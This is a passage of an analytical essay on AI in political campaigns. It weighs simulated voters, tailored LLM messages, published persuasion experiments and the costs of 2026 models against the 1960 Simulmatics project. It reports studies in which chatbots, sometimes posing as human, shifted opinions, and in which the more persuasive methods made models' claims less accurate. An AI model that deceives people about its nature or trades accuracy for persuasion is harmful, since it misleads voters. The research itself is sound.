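The same formula gives the value of choosing a separate message for each segment. Suppose the effects of ten messages have a spread of 1 point in general appeal and a further, independent spread of 0.5 points in how well each message suits a particular segment. With perfect prediction and many segments, the best single message gains 1 × 1.54 = 1.54 points over a random one. Within a segment, the total spread is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 points, so the best message for that segment gains 1.12 × 1.54 = 1.72 points. Tailoring therefore adds about 0.18 points. With only two equal segments it adds about 0.09, because the best single message already suits both fairly well. These values are also illustrative, and real segments may differ more or less.

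Imperfect predictions reduce the benefit further. Suppose predictions correlate .5 with general appeal but only .1 with the part specific to a segment. If the campaign discounts the segment-specific predictions for their low accuracy, tailoring adds less than a hundredth of a point. If it uses them uncorrected, tailoring can gain less than sending everyone the same letter. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that simulated differences in attitudes between segments were two to four times too large. If a simulation doubles the differences in message effects between segments but gets the spread in general appeal right, choosing by segment gains 1.54 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5)/√2, or 0.60 points, compared with 0.77 for the best single letter. To break even, the segment-specific predictions would need a correlation of about .41.

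These predictions may be the weaker part. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Tailoring depends on an interaction between the message and the voter's traits. Most interactions in psychology experiments are probably of other kinds, so this is only indirect evidence.

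People also have trouble predicting how well messages will work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages promoting masks would affect Republicans and Democrats separately. Their predictions correlated with the actual effects but were too high, especially for Democrats, on whom the messages had no effect. Academics and practitioners predicted better than laypeople in this study.

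For LLMs, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing political messages by voter segment. It gave six models real media content containing persuasion techniques and measured whether they endorsed it. Partisan personas made the reactions more polarised, especially to messages that used those techniques. But its research questions concern the models' reactions, and a wide gap between simulated partisans is useful to a campaign only if real partisans differ as much.

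More data about each voter has not solved the problem. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built simulated twins of people from their answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with 1,784 of those people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between people and their twins was .20, against .145 for personas made from 14 demographic facts. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking ten people. The .20 measures how well twins distinguish one person's answer from another's, so it is not the r in the selection formula, which requires a correlation across messages.

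Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins from the same data set. The twins could reproduce average effects but showed little about which people differed from the average. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly reassigning simulated answers among people can leave an average effect intact while removing everything the answers reveal about individuals. They also studied what partisans believe the other side thinks of them, where knowing someone's party ought to help. Newer models and richer personal data improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need. Twins like these might help a campaign choose one letter for everybody, but not decide which woman should get which letter.

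A measurement of r for the segment-specific part of a political message's effect is missing. Bickley mentions that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, but accuracy within a group does not show that the model can predict how a message's effect differs between groups. In the example where tailoring did harm, predictions still correlate about .35 with true effects inside every segment, because they capture some of each message's general appeal. Researchers would have to fix their predictions in advance, randomly assign the same messages within several segments, and check whether the model had predicted the differences between segments.

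Such a test would need about 10,000 people to measure each message in each segment with a standard error of half a point. Ten messages and four segments would therefore take 400,000 people, several times as many as took part in all 70 of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. Testing more messages with fewer people on each could reduce the total, since the aim is to estimate a correlation and not an exact figure for every message. Argyle et al. (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which is a reason to expect little from choosing messages by segment until someone runs such a test.

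### Using predictions to design the experiment

Simulated voters can also make a real experiment more precise without determining its result. Gui and Kim (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design*, have an LLM predict how each participant would respond with and without the treatment. They add the two predictions, pair people with similar totals, and randomly choose one person in each pair for the treatment. This makes the treatment and control groups more alike than simple randomisation would. In data from four earlier experiments, the method would have reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 10 to 50 per cent.

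With a reduction of that size, the hospital campaign would need between 39,000 and 70,000 women per group, instead of 78,000, to detect a half-point advantage for the tailored letter. Bad predictions would waste the effort of pairing but would not bias the result, because chance still decides who gets the letter. The reduction might be smaller, since the campaign can already pair women by party and past turnout without an LLM.

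## Whether tailored messages persuade more

Choosing a letter for each segment is worth the effort only if voters respond better to a letter written for people like them. In the hospital example, the tailored letter gained two points, but only half a point came from the tailoring. Published experiments on real people are easy to misread because many measure how well an LLM persuades, and only some measure how much tailoring adds.

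### How far a language model moves opinion

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference from 0 (entirely for one candidate) to 100 (entirely for the other). Among 2,306 Americans, those who talked with a bot supporting Donald Trump ended up 2.9 points closer to him than those who talked with a bot supporting Kamala Harris (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap was 10.0 points in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, the American bots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump.

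These gaps overstate what one campaign could gain, because the opposing bots moved the two groups in opposite directions. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, was 8.4 points higher after a talk with a bot supporting him than after a talk with one supporting his opponent. Among those who talked with the bot supporting Carney, the share rose by only 5.0 points from before the conversation.

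A referee asked in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* how many people had switched sides, because a move from 100 to 98 on the scale may mean very little. The answers on voting intention help address this question. The pro-Harris bot raised the share of Americans intending to vote for her by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump bot raised his share by 1.4. The average ad in Swayable's tests moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The comparison is rough because Swayable used a control group, while the bot figures compare the same people before and after.

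Lin and colleagues also tested about 500 people on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances, and found larger effects. Strong opponents who talked with a bot that favoured the measure moved 14.8 points towards supporting it compared with a control group (6.0 to 23.7), although there were only 99 of these opponents. The candidate with the hospital plan may be in a similar position, since few voters will have a settled opinion on paying hospitals to keep maternity wards open.

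In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) had 19 LLMs try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved agreement by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a message moved agreement by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

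### LLMs against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared LLMs directly with people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the LLMs' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This is evidence that LLMs persuade about as well as people do, not that they fail to persuade. The results varied considerably, and chance would not explain about three quarters of that variation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and most of the models tested were already old by then.

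Newer models seem to persuade better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, they compared four of them with a real campaign video in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition charged to state residents. The video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 points over a placebo (standard error 1.3), while conversations with the LLMs raised it by 20.3 points (standard error 0.9). An earlier study in a similar setting, also involving Kalla and Le, found no significant difference between an LLM and human campaign material.

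The evidence on their other issue, the minimum wage, is less direct. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so Chen, Kalla and Le took the advertisement's effect from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. They estimated effects of 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the LLMs. In November 2025 they tested four models, three of them new, without any advertisement. The estimates ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

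These percentages count everyone who moved from opposition or indifference to support, so comparing the 20 points here with the 9 points on the British agreement scale does not show that the newer models are twice as persuasive. The two treatments also differed greatly in length. The video ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words and responded to whatever the participant said. For a campaign choosing between the two, the experiment shows which is more persuasive to people who sit through either one, but it does not show that an LLM would write a better one-minute advertisement.

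### What tailoring adds

Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested tailoring before campaigns could have an LLM write to each voter. According to *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), Tappin's team first tested messages on real people, then used machine learning to choose messages that worked better for particular demographic groups. The team had therefore measured the differences between groups that a campaign relying on simulated voters has to guess. Even so, Argyle and colleagues list the study among those with "more muted and conditional results".

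Later experiments with LLMs gave conflicting results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write microtargeted political messages and found that targeting added little. Simchon and colleagues (2024) and Matz and colleagues (2024) used older models and reported that tailoring did help. Matz and colleagues matched messages to readers' psychological profiles, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that these messages beat non-personalised ones in four studies.

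Salvi and colleagues (2025) are often cited as evidence that personalisation makes debate more persuasive. They gave GPT-4 demographic facts about its opponent, and Meguellati and colleagues report that it was more persuasive than a human debater about two times in three. That advantage could come from either the personal data or the use of an LLM. The study also tested GPT-4 without the data, which is the right comparison for tailoring, but Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants for each version, too few to measure a small difference between them.

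Argyle and colleagues designed experiments to separate the two effects. In May 2024 they recruited 1,862 Americans for a study on immigration and 1,819 for one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, or a six-turn conversation in which it either argued directly or encouraged them to come up with their own reasons to change their minds. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

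The effects mostly fell between 2.5 and 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the general one. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably have detected differences above about 1.5 points, so the result rules out a large benefit from this kind of tailoring but not a small one.

Argyle and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests why tailoring made so little difference. The tailored and general messages were worded differently, but GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of their main arguments were largely the same. The researchers intended this, so that they could change the presentation without changing the substance. The hospital campaign would change the argument itself, telling rural women about the drive to the maternity ward and suburban men about the cost, and the experiment is weaker evidence against that kind of tailoring. The experiment's general message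 also used one important fact about each reader, since GPT-4 always argued against the side that the person was on.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had enough participants to detect much smaller differences. They personalised conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model saw the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations and the participants' opinions, along with nine demographic and political facts about them. In the third, a separate model used all this information to choose the most promising of several replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

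Hackenburg and colleagues give 8.5 points as the corresponding effect without personalisation, so the 0.43 points added by tailoring increased persuasion by about 5 per cent. A campaign could get the same total change in opinion by holding general conversations with 105 people instead of tailored ones with 100. The 0.43-point gain is the best single estimate of what personal data adds to an LLM's conversation. It is consistent with Argyle and colleagues' results, since an effect that size would have been far too small for them to detect.

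### Tailored compared with what

Much of the disagreement over whether tailored messages persuade more comes from what they are compared with. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the same messages led to very different conclusions depending on the comparison. The researchers showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming the party, and others in no particular voice. When it wrote as a partisan, the model took on a role, as a simulated voter does, but it wrote the message instead of reacting to it.

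When GPT-4 argued against vaccine mandates, its ordinary message was just as persuasive as one in the voice of the reader's own party. People found their own party's voice 3.7 points more persuasive than the other party's, but that gap alone overstates the benefit of tailoring, because it arose entirely from the other party's voice being less persuasive than the ordinary message. On the claim that elections are rigged, the matched voice was 4.3 points more persuasive than the mismatched one and 2.6 points more persuasive than the ordinary one, though the 2.6-point difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

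Across all three issues, the matched voice had no significant advantage over either alternative. GPT-4 may have been poor at imitating partisans, since participants correctly identified the party it was playing only 46 per cent of the time. A model that imitated them better might gain more from matching. The ordinary messages were already more persuasive on average than messages by professional political consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one.

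Two experiments on charity offer the closest parallel to the 1960 voter types and some of the better evidence for tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 types by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six appeals for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among them or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some appeals fitted the reader's type, some were general, and some fitted a very different type, so an older religious conservative might see an appeal meant for a young secular liberal.

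In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matched appeals raised more than mismatched ones but no more than general ones. In the second, with 642, matched appeals received 13.7 per cent of the bonus and general ones 11.1 per cent, a significant difference. This advantage was measured in money instead of opinions, and the appeals were matched to rough demographic types.

The gain was only about a quarter of a cent per appeal, and because each participant had a fixed budget, some of it may be money that would otherwise have gone to another appeal on the same page. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first but had new human writers, each of whom wrote for people of their own type. Participants rated GPT-4.5's matched and general appeals as equally persuasive in both experiments. The new gain may therefore come partly from the human writers' firsthand knowledge of their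 audience, although the effect of matching on donations did not differ significantly between human and LLM writers.

The table shows the estimates that compare tailored messages with a general message, along with any comparisons with a mismatched one. Positive numbers mean the tailored message was more persuasive.

| Experiment | Basis for tailoring | Compared with a general version | Compared with a mismatched version |
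|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and political views | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographic facts | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) | Not tested |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, arguing for a position | Party | +1.2 points, not significant | +1.7 points, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, arguing against a position | Party | −1.3 points, not significant | +0.6 points, not significant |
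| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | No clear difference | Matched appeals raised more |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | +2.6 per cent of the bonus | +2.7 per cent of the bonus |

The comparison with a mismatched message matters because campaigns make mistakes about who their voters are. Suppose a tailored letter gains 0.4 points over a general one with the right kind of reader and loses 1.7 points with the wrong kind. If the campaign classifies a share p of its readers correctly, tailoring beats the general letter only if 0.4 × p is greater than 1.7 × (1 − p), so p must be above 81 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the experiments suggest effects of about this size. Simulated voters picked the wrong segment at least half the time in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's test, so a campaign relying on them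 might do better to send everyone the same letter.

How researchers measure success also affects the results. Caffier and colleagues note that in several studies favourable to tailoring, people rated personalised texts as more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings can overstate how much a message will influence people. In the charity experiments, ratings and donations were only moderately correlated.

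### A conversation already adapts to the voter

A chatbot that knows nothing about a voter beforehand can still ask her what she cares about and answer her objections. The general version in the British experiments could do this too, so the 0.43 points measure how much advance information adds to what a model can learn in a few minutes of talk, not the value of responding to the individual.

Chen, Kalla and Le found some evidence that chatbots persuade more when they respond to the person. They had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for the chatbot's use of ten strategies. Opinions changed more when the chatbot asked about the person's situation or replied directly to what the person had said, and less when it openly rebutted the person. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so the causation may run the other way. Someone who is already open to persuasion probably tells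 the chatbot more, which gives it more to respond to.

In the Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues asked each participant which policy issue was most important to them, and the bots discussed that issue. In 1960, Simulmatics needed tens of thousands of old interviews to estimate what a low-income rural Protestant woman cared about. Asking voters directly only works once they have agreed to take part, so a campaign would still need some other basis for deciding what to put in a letter.

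Lin and colleagues also tested a version without personalisation in Poland. The gap between the two bots' audiences shrank by 1.6 points from 9.9, but the interval runs from a 6.0-point decrease to a 2.9-point increase. Personalisation could have accounted for more than half of the effect or weakened it, so this result adds little to the much more precise British estimate.

One result on turnout from the same experiment does favour personalisation. Supporters of the liberal candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, became 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote after talking with his standard bot than after talking with his opponent's. Without personalisation, the effect was 5.2 points smaller (1.0 to 9.4), enough to eliminate it. But two other changes unrelated to personalisation, including one that barred the bot from using facts, reduced the effect by 3.6 and 6.0 points. Since every altered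 version did worse than the standard bot by a similar amount, the standard bot's result may have been high by chance. The standard bot also did not raise turnout intentions among supporters of the other candidate, Karol Nawrocki. The test is worth repeating because getting supporters to vote is a large part of campaigning.

### What paid participants cannot show

Nearly everyone in these experiments came from an online panel and was paid to take part. Argyle and colleagues paid $3. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues let people leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that people found the conversations interesting once they had begun, but we can infer little from it about how many voters would start one with a candidate's chatbot in their own time.

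If 3 per cent of the voters a campaign invites have the conversation, and it moves each of them by 8.5 points, the average effect on everyone invited is 8.5 × 0.03, or about a quarter of a point. If 40 per cent of that effect remains a month later, it is about a tenth of a point. The 3 per cent is invented, but any realistic figure would shrink the effect greatly. Those who accept are also likely to be unusual. The referee of Lin and colleagues' paper pointed out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments, and that real campaigns face distraction, cynicism and reluctance.

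Nature Asia adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. The warning might have weakened the effects by putting people on their guard, or strengthened them by leading people to treat the conversation as an exercise and concede points they would resist from a real campaign.

The missing party label is probably more important. Argyle and colleagues cite earlier research in which information changed people's minds only when there were no strong cues about which political group it came from, and their own messages contained none. A Senate candidate's letter about maternity wards carries the candidate's name, and some people will read no further. The effects would probably be smaller with such cues, but LLMs might keep their advantage over consultants or campaign videos, since all of them would become less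 persuasive.

The experiments also did not record how anyone voted. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions immediately after the conversation, with no opposing campaign to respond to it. Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after more than a month and found that about a third of the effect remained, but they too asked about opinions. A change in one political outcome does not guarantee a change in another. Argyle and colleagues report that Dobber and colleagues, whose research included a small field experiment on microtargeting in a multi-party election, found different results for support for a candidate, support for a party, vote intention and actual votes.

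But paid experiments may also understate the benefit of tailoring, because participants have to look at the message whether or not it interests them. At home, a woman in a farming county might throw away a letter about health policy but open one about the hospital in her own town. If tailoring works mainly by getting people's attention, paid experiments will miss most of its benefit.

The charity experiments give this idea mixed support. Participants could like or dislike each appeal, as on social media. In both experiments, they liked human-written appeals more when these were written for their own type than when they were general, but GPT-4.5's matched appeals had no significant advantage over its general ones. To settle the question for the hospital letters, the campaign would have to send general and tailored versions to real addresses at random and count everyone, including those who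 never opened the envelope.

### What strong general persuasion does to the case for voter types

If one argument works nearly as well on everybody, a campaign doesn't need to know which of 480 types a voter belongs to. In the British experiments, several of the other changes that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made had much larger effects than personalisation.

| Change to the LLM | Added persuasion, in points |
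|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies with a model that predicts persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

None of these larger gains requires data about voter types. The third relies on predicting how people will respond, but the model bases its predictions on 56,283 earlier conversations with real people and uses those predictions to find replies that work on people in general. This is a more promising use of prediction than asking a simulated rural woman which letter she prefers.

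Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the gains come mostly from information. Across their prompting strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. On that estimate, personalising a conversation adds about as much persuasion as one or two more factual claims. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When their bots could not use facts, the effect on candidate preference fell by more than half in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland.

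Chen, Kalla and Le, however, found no overall benefit when they gave their models the same instruction to rely on information. It helped Claude but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The best general instruction may therefore depend on the model, and a campaign would have to test it. Chen, Kalla and Le also suggest that forbidding an LLM to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally, which would exaggerate the importance of facts in Lin and colleagues' results. In the British experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

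Voter data could still be useful for targeting. In the American experiment, the bots changed candidate preferences mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, and they raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they promoted. A campaign that knows a voter's party and how often she votes can choose whether to try to change her preference or to encourage her to vote. In exploratory analyses of the other two countries, the trait that best predicted a large effect was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland, where older people moved less. Neither was among the seven traits that defined the 1960 voter types, so sorting people by traits such as religion and region may be a poor way to find those whom a bot can persuade.

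The best argument for caring about a small gain from tailoring is that campaigns compete. Both parties can use the same LLM with the same instructions, and if they reach the same voters, much of the general persuasion may cancel out. In that case, an extra 0.43 points for the party with better data would matter more than it appears to. But a party could just as easily lose that advantage by using last year's model, and most voters will not hear from both sides equally. A campaign that sends a good general message to many more people than its opponent reaches should expect to gain more than one that knows its voters slightly better.

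## Which costs fall and which do not

How many voters a campaign can reach depends on its budget. LLMs have made some items in that budget almost free and barely changed the cost of others. Simulmatics charged for most of the items that are now cheap.

### The price of the 1960 simulation

According to Lepore, Simulmatics charged $65,000 for its first report, on Black voters. Her 2020 essay in the *New Yorker* puts the price at nearly $600,000 in 2020 money. The client was the Democratic Advisory Council, an arm of the party's national committee that supported Stevenson. Simulmatics could reuse the data bank in its three later reports for the Kennedy campaign, so they should have cost much less to produce.

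The $65,000 comes to 65 cents for each of the 100,000 interviews. Simulmatics could work so cheaply because Gallup, Roper and their customers had already paid the interviewers. It presumably spent its own money on staff to find the old polls, punch them onto cards and sort the questions, and on researchers to write the program and the report. The company owned no computer and rented time on one of the few large IBM machines in New York. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, a 40-minute query would have cost about $330, a small part of the total.

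Simulmatics relied on other people's interviews, so it could not enlarge a small group of respondents with more programming. Only 6,564 of the people in the data bank were Black, and 4,050 of those lived in the North. The first report depended mainly on this Northern group because most Black Southerners could not vote.

The price also meant Greenfield needed a sponsor, which gave people in the party a chance to object. Newton Minow sent his objections to the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. According to the *New Yorker* essay, Schlesinger was also troubled by the thought of politicians having their words "cleared with the machine", but he did not want to obstruct new science, so he let the project go ahead.

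### The same work at 2026 prices

Companies that sell access to LLMs charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more per token for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends. To fill a table as large as the one Simulmatics built, a campaign would ask 480 × 52 = 24,960 questions. Suppose each question, including the description of the voter, takes 500 tokens and each answer takes 100.

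The campaign might also test 20 draft letters on each of the 480 voter types, ten times each because the answers vary. This would take 20 × 480 × 10 = 96,000 trials. A short letter adds about 300 tokens, so each trial uses 800 input tokens and 100 output tokens.

Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives November's prices for OpenAI's two newest models, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives the price of its cheapest. The assumptions about length produce these bills:

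| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | 24,960 questions | 96,000 letter trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2.50 | $12.50 | $15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $50 | $250 | $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

For the questions, Sol would read 12.5 million tokens for $25 and write 2.5 million for another $25. The customer also pays for any reasoning the model does before answering, so a thousand extra tokens per answer would raise the total for Sol from $300 to about $1,500. Discounts could lower the bill. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra for requests that can wait, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists repeated input at 5 per cent of the usual rate. The repeated-input discount might help here, since the campaign would send each letter 4,800 times.

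Sol's row is the most useful of the three because Verasight used GPT-6 Sol, at the same price, to forecast the 2026 Senate races. Verasight's 14,000 simulated voters would have cost about $28 on these assumptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether Luna imitates voters as well as Sol does, so its answers, at $15, may be worse.

No voters answered the questions behind the $50 table, so it is not equivalent to the 1960 table. A survey in which 21 people of each type answered all 52 questions would need about 10,000 respondents. At the $3 Argyle and colleagues paid each participant, it would cost at least $30,000, plus the extra cost of finding people of the rarest types. That is still far below the inflation-adjusted 1960 price, but the saving comes from online survey panels, not LLMs.

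Writing has become cheaper still. In 1960 a campaign needed a person to write each version of a letter. Sol could write 480 versions for about $2, or a separate letter to each of 20,000 rural women for about $80. Assuming that printing and posting cost 70 cents a letter, sending 20,000 letters would cost $14,000, and writing a separate one for each woman would add less than 1 per cent.

### What falling AI prices are worth to a campaign

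In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. They compared the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

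The rate for simulated voters may differ, because imitating a Protestant farmer is not much like solving a physics problem. Earlier estimates of the yearly fall, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows from 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32 per cent two years later.

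List prices have also fallen. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Two months later it released GPT-6 Luna at half the reduced price or less. The questions and letter trials together would have cost about $160 before the July cut, $32 after it and $15 by late September.

Further price cuts will make little difference to a campaign. Another thirteenfold cut would reduce the Sol bill from $300 to $23, and the $277 saved would pay to print and post about 400 letters.

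A campaign could save much more on testing letters with real people. If a simulation's predictions correlate .5 with the true effects, it can replace 8,300 voters, who would cost around $25,000 at $3 each. If the correlation is .1, the simulation costs the same but can replace only 250 voters, who would cost $750.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Real voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, so a simulated voter's approval of a letter does not amount to a vote. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this distinction between receiving and accepting a message from the political scientist John Zaller in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Most persuasion experiments measure only acceptance. Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 people from Prolific, then estimated exposure cost, the cost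 of getting one voter to see a message or take part in a conversation.

The first experiment had 5,150 participants and concerned in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. One group watched an unrelated video. Another watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The rest talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which told some participants it was an AI and others it was human. Its prompt drew on training that earlier researchers had given door-to-door canvassers.

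The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Each treatment raised the share of people supporting the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 at the follow-up. Whether the chatbot called itself human made no measurable difference.

Few campaign advertisements last three minutes, so the second experiment, with 5,267 participants, used real advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It covered tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms, and a $15 minimum wage. On the minimum wage, the messages argued against the increase, so that the experiment included a conservative position. The chatbot was the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the three issues, the advertisements and the chatbot moved almost exactly the same share of people into support. On the five-point scale, the advertisements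 did better by 0.06 points (standard error 0.025).

To find the exposure cost of a chatbot, Chen and colleagues recruited people in three ways. They first spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements through Meta, which produced 55 conversations. They then offered people $1 to take part, and got 102 conversations for $264 in advertisements and gift cards. Finally, they paid people on Prolific. For ordinary campaigning, they used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand views.

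| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

If the effect is 5 points, one person in 20 changes position, so persuading one voter costs 20 times as much as one conversation. The study appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, and Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published range for chatbots as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, and that person may still not vote for the candidate who proposes it.

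The chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation to run. If AI were free, the cheapest conversation would still cost $2.34, and the Meta figure would fall only from $74 to $73. The British experiments suggest that tailoring a conversation with personal data makes it about 5 per cent more persuasive, which would lower the $74 to about $70, not counting the cost of the data.

### How the comparison depends on one assumption

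The chatbot and the advertisement had the same effect in the experiments, but the table gives the chatbot an effect a hundred times as large. People in a survey have to watch an advertisement and know they should pay attention, while people on YouTube are waiting for something else. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the advertisement's survey effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They kept the chatbot's effect at 100 per cent.

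With the median answer, the cost per voter persuaded by YouTube falls from $100 to about $7, far below any of the chatbot figures. Advertisements need to keep only about 2 per cent of their survey effect to match the cheapest chatbot on cost. Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views would give a cost of $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even under the 1 per cent assumption. The table uses $50 per thousand views because practitioners said that real prices in the 2024 election were much higher than Google's figures.

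A discount of zero for chatbots is hard to defend, though it is reasonable to discount them less than advertisements, since a person who types replies must be paying some attention. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta engaged with the chatbot less than those on Prolific, where the 5-point effect came from. The Meta figures also count a conversation as soon as the person has typed one statement, while half of the experiments' participants took at least four turns. Counting only people who typed at least two statements raises the $53 figure to about $73. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the chatbot seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

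If advertisements keep 1 per cent of their effect, chatbots must keep roughly half to three quarters of theirs to be cheaper. If advertisements keep 14 per cent, chatbots can't be cheaper on these figures. The study is therefore better evidence that exposure makes up most of a chatbot's cost than that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

In the later comparison with a campaign video on tuition, newer models were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video. If the lasting effect of a conversation also rose by half, from 5 points to 7.5, and exposure cost stayed the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from between $48 and $74 to between $32 and $49. A more persuasive model can thus save a campaign far more than a cheaper one, but this calculation still assumes that the full effect holds outside the survey.

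### Finding enough people to talk to

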